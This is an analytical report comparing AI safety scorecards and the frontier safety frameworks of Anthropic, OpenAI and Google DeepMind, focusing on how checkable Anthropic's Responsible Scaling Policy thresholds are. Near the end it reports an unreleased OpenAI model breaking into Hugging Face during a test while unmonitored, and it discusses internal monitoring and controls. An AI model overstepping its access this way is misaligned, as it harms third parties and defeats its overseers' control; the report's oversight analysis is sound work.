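Each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered. One might base a grade for Safety Frameworks mostly on whether the company had promised to pause, and another on whether it had named someone to take responsibility. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A B- could mean that every reviewer chose B-, or that half chose A- and half chose C-.

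FLI gave the reviewers a description of each grade, but the descriptions leave a lot to their judgement. In the Current Harms domain, a B means "rare moderate failures" and a C means "occasional moderate failures". The index repeatedly criticises companies for setting thresholds in words rather than numbers, and its own grade boundaries have the same weakness.

| Edition | Companies | Reviewers | Anthropic's grade and score |
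|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 7 | C (2.13) |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 6 | C+ (2.64) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 8 | C+ (2.67) |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 7 | C+ (2.66) |

The only big change in the score was a rise between the first two editions. FLI also changed the panel and the indicators between those editions, so it's hard to say how much of the rise was due to Anthropic. Since then the score has stayed within 0.03 points, even though Anthropic replaced its whole policy and dropped the pause commitment, so the overall score is not a sensitive measure of the RSP.

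### How much does a hundredth of a point mean?

Anthropic's domain grades changed much more than its overall score did. The table compares the Summer 2026 edition with the previous one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Points | Summer 2026 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | 3.0 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | C+ | 2.3 | B- | 2.7 |
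| Safety Frameworks | C+ | 2.3 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D | 1.0 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | B- | 2.7 | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | A- | 3.7 | B+ | 3.3 |
| Average of these points | | 2.50 | | 2.55 |
| Score FLI published | | 2.67 | | 2.66 |

The six Summer 2026 letter grades add up to 15.3 points, an average of 2.55. The published score is 2.66 because the letters are rounded and FLI calculates the score from the unrounded domain averages.

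FLI seems to round its letter grades down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but FLI calls it a C+. Each of the nine companies also has a published score higher than the average of its letter grades, which would be unlikely if FLI rounded to the nearest grade. If FLI rounds every letter down, Anthropic's six letter grades are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to about 2.90.

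Between the two editions, the average of Anthropic's letter grades rose by 0.05 and its published score fell by 0.01. Neither change is meaningful. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a B to a B-, the domain's average falls by 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 and the overall score falls by 0.06 / 6 = 0.01, which would account for the whole drop in the published score. The panel also changed between these editions, with two reviewers leaving and a new one joining.

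Rounding also explains some confusion about OpenAI's grade. Its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The scorecard in the Summer 2026 edition lists a C, which matches the score, but a sentence elsewhere in the same document still gives the grade as a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. Anthropic was also close to a cutoff, missing a B- by 0.04 points.

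The larger gaps are more reliable. Anthropic is 0.38 ahead of OpenAI and 0.65 ahead of Google DeepMind, and the fourth company, Meta, scored only 1.32. Grades would have to shift by more than one full step (from B- to C+, for example) in nearly every domain to put OpenAI ahead.

### What Anthropic's C+ covers

Most of the overall grade has little to do with the RSP, because Safety Frameworks is one of six equally weighted domains. An F there would have lowered Anthropic's score only to about 2.2, a C overall, and put it second, just behind OpenAI.

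Anthropic scored highest in Information Sharing, where it was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and a specification of how its models should behave. It did well on governance partly because it had published a whistleblower policy; OpenAI was the only other company that had. In Current Harms, the reviewers liked its safety benchmark results and its refusal to help with domestic surveillance, but criticised its work for the US military. All of this may matter to a user deciding whether to trust the company, but none of it shows whether the company's thresholds are in the right place.

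The Risk Assessment domain is more relevant to the policy because it covers the tests that Anthropic's decisions under the policy depend on. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for automated research and for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Another complained of "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". FLI now ranks OpenAI first in this domain because OpenAI tests for more dangers and uses more outside testers, although OpenAI and Anthropic both have a C+.

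Anthropic's lowest grade was a D+ in Existential Safety, which tied with OpenAI's for the highest in the industry. This domain covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and FLI's panel thought no company had one. A reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". That judgment is as much about an unsolved scientific problem as about the company, and better wording in the RSP would do little to change it.

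The B- for Safety Frameworks is the closest thing to a grade for the policy itself. It rose from a C+ after Anthropic removed the pause commitment, which is slightly odd because the reviewers condemned the removal and FLI recommended reversing it. In the grading sheet, FLI's staff described the newer policy's outside review of compliance as a positive change, which may have raised the grade. The panel was also different, and the rise could be tiny, because an average that goes from 2.69 to 2.70 turns a C+ into a B-. The higher grade therefore doesn't show that the panel preferred the new policy to the old one without qualification.

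FLI's grade covers both v3.2 of the RSP and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic keeps for legal purposes. The framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the RSP's four thresholds leave out, and defines large-scale harm with numbers. Stelling and colleagues had considered only the RSP, which they thought was the more comprehensive of the two. Any credit an FLI reviewer gave Anthropic for covering manipulation was therefore for something outside the RSP.

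Even v3.2 was out of date when the reviewers received their evidence, because v3.3 had taken effect eight days earlier. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, a day after Axios covered the results. Anthropic published five versions in less than five months, so an index that comes out twice a year will usually grade an old one.

### The overlap between the scorecards

SaferAI and FLI released their summer 2025 results on the same day, and Semafor reported that the two analyses were in line with each other. The two assessments are not fully independent, because FLI's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators, under the same names.

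For the 2026 edition, SaferAI also supplied evidence that staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used to prepare the grading sheets. FLI acknowledges this and notes that its own reviewers did all the scoring. The overlap may have been greater in the summer 2025 edition, because its indicator sheet lists percentage scores for each company on criteria like SaferAI's.

The overlap between the SaferAI and FLI scorecards matters most where they agree. SaferAI found that companies rarely said how much risk they would accept, and FLI's reviewers found that thresholds were rarely quantitative. But FLI's reviewers worked from a sheet with a row headed "Setting a Risk Tolerance", taken from SaferAI's scheme. If that scheme gives too much weight to stated limits, or too little to something else, both scorecards will share the mistake. Their agreement that Anthropic has the best framework is also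 weaker evidence than the same finding from two separate investigations.

The reviewers still used their own judgment. SaferAI scored Meta's framework one point higher than Google DeepMind's, while FLI's panel gave DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Stelling and colleagues rewarded Meta for describing specific ways a catastrophe might happen, and marked DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The rankings may also differ because FLI's panel reviewed later versions of both policies.

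A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, is now mainly of historical interest because it was last updated in September 2025, before the rewrite of the RSP. Researcher Zach Stein-Perlman used it to rate in detail what AI companies were doing to avert catastrophe, covering much more than their published policies. He gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. The difference in Meta's scores shows how much a company can gain from a well-written framework if the assessor looks at nothing else. FLI used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, along with work published since, as evidence for the Existential Safety domain of its index.

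The groups also share people. Trager, one of FLI's reviewers, also works for GovAI, which has published its own commentary on the RSP. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic's compliance document. FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and none of these roles is a financial tie to Anthropic. But counting SaferAI, FLI, GovAI and Encode as four separate critics overstates the number of independent opinions.

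### Bias and the limits of public evidence

Axios noted that several of FLI's reviewers share the concerns it campaigns on, which probably makes the grades harsher. A panel that thought catastrophe unlikely would hardly have failed all but three companies in Existential Safety. Bias is a less convincing explanation for the ranking, because reviewers who dislike the race to build advanced AI should mark Anthropic down at least as much as Meta.

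Some indicators favour companies that cooperate with FLI. Of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, one records whether the company filled in FLI's survey and another whether it endorsed the 2025 statement against superintelligence that FLI organised. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, these two would make up a fifth of that domain and about 3% of the overall grade. The survey probably has a bigger indirect effect, since a company that doesn't reply leaves gaps in the evidence for other domains too.

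Mistral, a French company that came last, objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can download the weights and add their own safeguards. The objection has some merit, because several indicators concern protections that a developer can maintain only while it controls access to the model. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so such a bias would help it against Mistral but would not affect its lead over OpenAI's closed models.

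A more basic problem is that both scorecards depend on what companies choose to publish. FLI admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its index includes some evidence of conduct, such as lawsuits, safety incidents and benchmark results, but in the Safety Frameworks category its reviewers graded promises. SaferAI's rating is based only on promises.

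Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share its safety test results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where such results normally appear. A company like that can score too high, while a careful company that writes little down can score too low. Stelling and colleagues reply that the careful company ought to publish these things anyway.

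They also warn that their grades reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could earn high marks for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor. Anthropic's RSP could therefore score well with badly chosen thresholds, or score poorly even if the staff who apply them make sensible decisions.

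Security is the clearest gap in the scorecards. Half of the ASL-3 standard concerns the theft of model weights, but the Future of Life Institute concedes that companies rarely disclose enough for it to assess how well they protect their weights.

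## Are its thresholds too vague for outsiders to check?

A threshold is checkable if two informed outsiders who see the same evidence would agree on whether a model has crossed it. Most of Anthropic's thresholds do not meet this standard. In October 2024 the company removed several numbers that had helped outsiders apply the thresholds, and it has since struggled to word its threshold for automated research. Its main defence is that the science of testing AI models is too immature for fixed numbers. That is a much better reason to expect the numbers to change than to publish none.

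A threshold can be clear but too high, like a speed limit of 200 miles an hour, so Anthropic could make its thresholds clearer without lowering them. Critics often raise vagueness and laxity together. In July 2025, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected to both unclear language and high thresholds.

Anthropic's rivals do no better. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They argue that a company that never states a limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. They add that stating a limit makes it obvious when the company later relaxes it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also asked for measurable thresholds.

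### The numbers that went in October 2024

Under v1.0, Anthropic specified its tests in advance and its board approved them. The policy also set a figure of 1% of computing power for elicitation, which means using extra training, better prompts or tools to get a model's best performance. Without elicitation, a model may score poorly only because the testers didn't try very hard.

Another figure was a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a dangerous one. It was measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, so a model that just cleared the buffer would still be a factor of 1.5 (6 / 4) short of the dangerous level when the next tests were due. Outsiders could check that arithmetic, even if they couldn't check the forecasts behind the buffer.

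Version 2.0 replaced all this with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Testers had to match the effort they would expect from real attackers and estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the result "more flexible and nuanced".

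Under v2.0 Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that the model was safe. This has one advantage over a fixed list of tests, which lets a company clear a model that passes them all even if its staff suspect the list missed something. But "sufficiently far" has no unit, so an outsider who read the case had no measurable threshold to check it against.

SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score over this update, calling it a step backwards because it replaced more precise commitments with qualitative descriptions. In the discussion under his post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, checked SaferAI's claim that the policy had become weaker and vaguer. He agreed that it was vaguer but had a mixed view on whether it was weaker. He thought the threshold for AI research was much higher than before, the biological one was probably about the same,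 and the security standard was no weaker, although both versions of it were "quite vague".

A harsher critic, commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that employees would now design tests "on the fly" and send the results to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release the model. The commenter called this "almost maximally flexible", because Anthropic had not defined the tests, the safeguards or how it would respond to the results.

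Calling the thresholds too vague for outsiders to check seems too strong. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that v2.0 was more specific about which groups of attackers the security measures had to stop, while the old text had said only "non-state actors". This persuaded Stein-Perlman to drop part of his criticism. He accepted that nobody yet knew which safeguards would work best and that promising particular ones could waste resources, but he still thought a strong version of a flexible promise required outside auditors.

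He worried that v2.0 would fail what some safety researchers call the LeCun test. A policy passes if it would still work at a company whose leaders shared the views of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI threatens human survival. Anthropic had a similar aim. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called for "exportable" risk governance in the summary of v2.0. A policy that depends on the good judgment of the people applying it is hard to export to a company where that judgment is worse.

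### Readers who could not agree

In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, informed readers also disagreed about what one sentence meant. Under v2.0, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since its last comprehensive assessment of a model, and carry out a new one if they had. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update read this as a promise of an assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic could check after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, which would follow the policy but miss the six-month deadline. A third reader thought the deadline applied to starting an assessment, not finishing it.

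Stein-Perlman didn't expect Anthropic to exploit the gap. He objected because his job was roughly to compare companies' promises, and he could not write that Anthropic had clearly made this one.

The older policy set numerical thresholds, and people misread those too. Under v1.0, a model reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded on more than 50% of "the tasks", each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman took this to mean the tasks listed in an appendix. When Anthropic, in its test report on Claude 3 Opus, treated the score on those tasks as only an early warning, he accused the company of misdescribing its own threshold.

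Another commenter reread the text and concluded that the 50% applied to the whole class of such tasks, from which Anthropic had picked five as a sample. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation and apologised. Claude 3 had not crossed the threshold on either reading.

The same commenter thought the five tasks made a poor early warning, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model can do 60% of all such tasks, which puts it over the threshold. If testers pick five at random, the model will pass two or fewer about 32% of the time and wrongly look safe. Version 1.0 was therefore less checkable than its admirers remember, because a percentage threshold is clear only if the set of tasks it refers to is clear.

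### What "double the rate of progress" means

The threshold for automated AI research is the best test of whether the policy's thresholds are too vague for outsiders to check, because Anthropic has tried hardest to define it and has repeatedly revised the definition.

| Version | What would cross the threshold | What Anthropic compares progress with |
|---|---|---|
| v2.0 (October 2024) | AI does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or one year brings two years' progress | The 2018 to early 2024 average, estimated at 35× a year |
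| v3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years' progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024, with no figure |
| v3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | The rate expected without much help from AI |
| v3.4 (July 2026) | The same two routes | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI |

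In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares the year's gain, making it 81-fold.

In this example, automation would have to deliver the extra progress through better algorithms, because AI researchers can't quickly build more chip factories. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 / 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Stein-Perlman did the same calculation with the figures in v2.0 and found that progress from everything except computing power would have to run about 2.7 times as fast as normal.

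Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. A survey in which staff reported working twice as fast would therefore not settle whether the threshold had been met.

An evaluator who wanted to apply the current threshold by this route would need to answer three questions:

- How fast are AI capabilities improving now, or how fast will they soon improve?
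- How fast would they have improved without much help from AI?
- Is it plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the difference, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity?

The attribution question probably causes the least trouble, although it sounds the most subjective. If progress doubled in a year when the company also hired twice as many researchers, two analysts might disagree about how much credit the AI systems deserve but both accept that a large share is plausible. Anthropic chose a low threshold here, which favours caution.

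The other two are harder to check. Effective compute can't be observed directly, and as Stein-Perlman noted, analysts infer it from noisy benchmark scores. He also pointed out that by the time a full year of doubled progress shows up in the data, the current pace will be faster still. Anthropic's wording allows for this, because the threshold is also met if the company *expects* progress to double. That makes the threshold safer, but it means outsiders would have to check a forecast rather than a measurement. The rate of progress without AI is even harder to check because it is hypothetical.

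### Why Anthropic kept rewording it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a fixed historical period for the comparison. Version 3.1 replaced that period with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and added the condition about the cause. Anthropic described most of the changes in version 3.1 as clarifications but acknowledged that this one was partly substantive.

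Under the new comparison in v3.1, Anthropic could have counted the threshold as crossed even if nobody looking at the trend would see any acceleration. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, perhaps because money or chips had run short, and that AI systems doing research made up the whole loss and kept it at 9-fold. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without them, because one year at 9-fold equals two years at 3-fold (3 × 3 = 9).

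In v3.4 Anthropic decided that this case should not count. Progress must also be double the fastest extended rate seen without much help from AI, which means 81-fold in this example. The company argued that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue as it is. It also tightened the wording on what comes next, from a trend that "could lead to" greater acceleration to one that "seems likely to". Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

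Version 3.4 makes the threshold slightly easier to check, whether or not Anthropic made these changes because its models were getting close to it. Two people with the data could look up the fastest past rate of progress and agree on it. But progress must be double both that rate and the rate without AI, and the evaluator still has to estimate the second.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that the company had met the threshold and that its newest model probably had not crossed it. An outsider could not have worked out either judgment from this text.

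On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.4 of the policy did not require that pause when the threshold was met, so it would not have helped anyone predict the pause.

### Is the science too immature for numbers?

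Anthropic first replied in 2024 that the science of evaluations is "not currently mature enough" to say with confidence how large the buffer should be. It made the point more broadly when it released v3.0. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, language models were essentially chat interfaces when the company wrote the first policy, but they can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks unaided. A list of tests written in 2023 would therefore have become outdated.

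Experience has given Anthropic some support. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian news report, describes the company's admission that several models came close to a threshold and no one could establish whether they had crossed it. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. A precise pass mark would not have solved this, because two outsiders could have agreed that a model scored 80% on a biology test and still not known whether it could help someone build a weapon.

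Good numerical thresholds are probably hard to set, since other companies haven't managed it either. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis, the dimension that covers limits and measurements. They suggest that the methods for risk analysis may still be under development.

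Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it can't give specific details in advance about which tests will decide whether a threshold has been passed. The policy instead relies on developers making a "strong argument" for safety, and it accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. This comes close to admitting that the thresholds can't be checked. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a policy built on flexibility and strong arguments ultimately depends on trust.

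According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic made the same defence as Hubinger, that the policy still had ASL-4 thresholds. But the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show when a model was getting near those thresholds.

Better wording can make a threshold clearer even when numbers can't. Until May 2026, the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic now describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and asks whether the model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The comparison is with what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Two experts might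 still disagree about a particular model, but they would be judging it against the same scenario.

### What a dated number would have cost

Critics can ask for a number that may later need revising. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic could have kept the sixfold buffer, labelled it a provisional estimate, and set a date to review it.

Setting a new number would have been only a small direct burden. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, stresses that Anthropic could always revise the policy. A new number needs the board's approval and a changelog entry, and Anthropic revised the policy often in 2026.

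False alarms are a more serious drawback, since a number that is too cautious could force a company to delay a harmless model. Anthropic met this problem with its 50% threshold for autonomy. By October 2024 it believed that the abilities in question did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. Critics may disagree with that decision, but everyone could see the old threshold, its replacement and Anthropic's stated reason only because the company had written the threshold down.

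Changing a published number can also hurt a company's reputation, because the company appears to be changing the rules to suit itself. Karnofsky expected v3.0 to upset people who had thought of the policy as binding. But that embarrassment is most of what makes published numbers useful to outsiders. If Anthropic had cut its buffer from sixfold to threefold, it would have had to explain why. When staff instead judge each time whether a model is "sufficiently far" from danger, they can relax their standard by the same amount without anyone noticing, perhaps even themselves.

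Anthropic has once published a dated estimate and shown how it reached it. The 35× figure in v2.0 was the product of 4.2× a year from computing power, 2.8× from better algorithms and 3× from improvements made after training. Anthropic labelled the last of these an informal estimate, and Stein-Perlman promptly suggested that it might be too high. Because the components were published, readers could calculate how much this mattered. With 2× in place of 3×, the baseline falls to about 24× a year, and the gain needed to cross the threshold falls by more than half, from roughly 1,200× (which Anthropic rounded to 1,000×) to about 550×.

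The current text has no equivalent. Its 9× is only an illustration and leaves out improvements after training, so it can't be compared exactly with the 35×. Even so, an analyst who established that effective compute had grown 200-fold in a year could not say whether progress had doubled without knowing Anthropic's actual baseline, because 200× is far above the 81× in the illustration and far below the 1,000× in v2.0.

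Elsewhere, Anthropic already publishes targets of the kind its critics want. Anthropic committed to a date for its Roadmap goal on finding jailbreaks, even though the science was immature. It rated its confidence as moderate and warned that progress on a research problem is hard to predict. The company has kept the original wording online beside the result.

The best remaining argument for not publishing the baseline is commercial secrecy, since publishing it might reveal to rivals how fast Anthropic's computing power or algorithms are improving. An index would avoid most of that problem. Anthropic could set its fastest pace without AI help at 1 and the threshold at 2, then give the current pace in each Risk Report as, hypothetically, 1.6 with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.1. Outsiders still couldn't recompute the figure, but they could watch it rise, and a reviewer with access to the private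 data could publicly confirm or dispute it.

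## Is a more detailed policy also stricter than its rivals' policies?

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's framework a B-, ahead of OpenAI's (C+) and Google DeepMind's (C), and the institute praised it as comparatively detailed. But it isn't the strictest of the three. OpenAI promises not to release a dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic stopped promising that in February 2026.

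People who praise a policy for its detail tend to conflate four properties: how specific the text is, how low its thresholds are, how demanding its safeguards are, and how firmly it binds the company. Anthropic's policy is the most specific, at least about procedure, but has no clear lead on thresholds. It sets a firmer minimum for safeguards against ordinary biological weapons, but OpenAI's policy requires more at the highest levels of danger and commits the company more firmly to stopping.

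### The Anthropic and OpenAI texts side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. The table compares this framework with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

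| Danger | Anthropic's threshold | Anthropic's own plan | OpenAI's threshold | OpenAI's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections or stronger | High: meaningful help for a novice | Adequate safeguards before release |
| Novel weapons | Model replaces one of a few hundred specialists | ASL-3 protections over more uses, plus policy advice | Critical: an expert can develop a dangerous new agent, or the model makes a regulated or new one unaided | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
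| Cyberattacks | None | None | Critical: model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | The same halt |
| Automated research | Model replaces all research staff, or progress doubles | Security research, internal monitoring, outside review | Critical: superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | The same halt |

Anthropic is more specific about procedure than OpenAI. It lists what a Risk Report must contain, asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, and has at least one of them see every section when it runs a full review. OpenAI promises outside tests of a model only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The difference is smaller in practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR and three other organisations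 would work inside the company as assessors.

OpenAI defines severe harm more specifically, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, whereas Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense. OpenAI also decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, a practice Anthropic gave up in October 2024. But this helps outsiders less than it might seem, because OpenAI's framework doesn't include the scores and its staff can weigh other evidence in the final decision.

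Much of the strictest detail in Anthropic's policy is in its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, these include controls strong enough to stop a developer's own chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff use the models. Anthropic's plan for itself includes no comparable control, so a reader who skims the policy could easily mistake the recommendation for a promise by the company.

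### Whose thresholds are lower?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for help to novices are nearly the same. OpenAI's is perhaps slightly lower, because it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots, so help that every chatbot now gives would still count. Anthropic's threshold has no stated baseline, and it requires help with both making and using a weapon.

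Anthropic's threshold for automated research may not be lower than OpenAI's, even though it requires progress only to double, while OpenAI's Critical level requires it to go about five times as fast for several months. OpenAI measures from the pace of 2024, while Anthropic measures from the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. If that pace was twice the 2024 pace, Anthropic's threshold would be four times the 2024 pace, close to OpenAI's five. If it was more than 2.5 times the 2024 pace, Anthropic's threshold would be higher than OpenAI's.

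OpenAI also has an earlier threshold for research. It rates a model High if the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. Anthropic has only the one threshold, although it concedes that an earlier one might be sensible.

The biggest difference is cybersecurity, which has no threshold in Anthropic's policy. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. These abilities resemble OpenAI's description of a Critical model, but they cross none of the RSP's thresholds. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos anyway, and its separate compliance document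 covers cyberattacks, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the danger, though the restriction can't be credited to the RSP.

### A model that helps a novice

Suppose a company finds that its new model could guide someone with a biology degree through making and releasing a known pathogen.

At Anthropic, the model would cross the CB-1 threshold, so the company would have to apply its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for that standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether to release the model. They would need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case for release depended heavily on the risks from rivals' models.

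At OpenAI, staff would send the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, and the group would decide whether the model was High. A second report would match each way the harm could happen with a safeguard and give evidence that the safeguard worked. The group would then recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject that recommendation, and a board committee would oversee the decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the group.

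Neither company needs an outsider's permission. If the safeguards work well, both would release the model and the difference in wording would hardly matter. The frameworks diverge when something goes wrong:

| What happens before release | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find a jailbreak that nobody can fix | May release if its protections still match ASL-3 and the two officers accept the risk | May not release until the risk is "sufficiently" low |
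| A rival releases a similar model with weak safeguards | Must still match ASL-3 | May weaken its safeguards, on certain conditions |

OpenAI is stricter in the first case. Because Anthropic doesn't guarantee it will meet the standard it recommends to others, it could keep every promise in its plan and still release a model that a determined novice could misuse. Anthropic is stricter in the second case because its promise to maintain or improve on ASL-3 has no exception for what rivals do.

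OpenAI's promise also depends on what counts as "sufficiently" low. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but complained that its sections on safeguards said almost nothing about the level of assurance OpenAI needed, so it "isn't much of a commitment". This is a fair criticism, because a company could set that level low and then meet it. Anthropic's minimum is at least tied to real safeguards, the original ASL-3 classifiers. Outsiders have attacked those classifiers and have some idea of how strong they were.

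Google DeepMind's framework is less clear about this case. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which of the company's internal bodies can stop a release independently of the executives, and found that the framework's thresholds still needed to be made measurable. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about whether the novice's model had crossed a threshold and who would have to act if it had.

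### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's halt at the Critical level is the strictest rule in either framework, and it was tested in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had Critical cyber abilities. As its framework required, OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

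The rule contributed to delays and extra computing at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned run on hold. It had also started to monitor its most capable models during training, which added roughly 20% to the computing required. The framework was not the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the stronger safeguards to both the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

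The episode also showed that OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, and so had not been monitoring it. A strict rule about dangerous models doesn't help if the company fails to notice that a model is dangerous.

The other weakness is that OpenAI sets the standard it must meet to end its own halt. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, when it already had preliminary evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new version among its announcements between 7 October and 9 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that by then the company had released a Critical model to a small group of vetted customers. The framework allows such a release once the safeguards are adequate, so it may have been safe, but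 outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's judgment of what "adequate" meant at that level.

Still, an outsider who had read OpenAI's framework could have predicted the slowdown in August, unlike Anthropic's pause in November.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Nearly all of these frameworks have the same basic parts, which Stelling and colleagues list as ways of finding and assessing risks, thresholds, safeguards, commitments to pause, and rules about who decides. They note that METR, the UK government's AI institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have all surveyed these common elements without scoring them. The frameworks also share many of the same gaps. Most contain almost nothing on how the company would discover a danger nobody has thought of, and many use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing. So a framework can have all the usual parts and still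 leave the company free to do what it likes.

Google DeepMind recently widened its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company. Its written thresholds now cover a broader range of risks than the RSP's, which include none for manipulation. The Future of Life Institute recommended that DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer and an annual outside review of its procedures, so it clearly leads DeepMind on accountability, but its lead is less clear on how to respond to a dangerous model.

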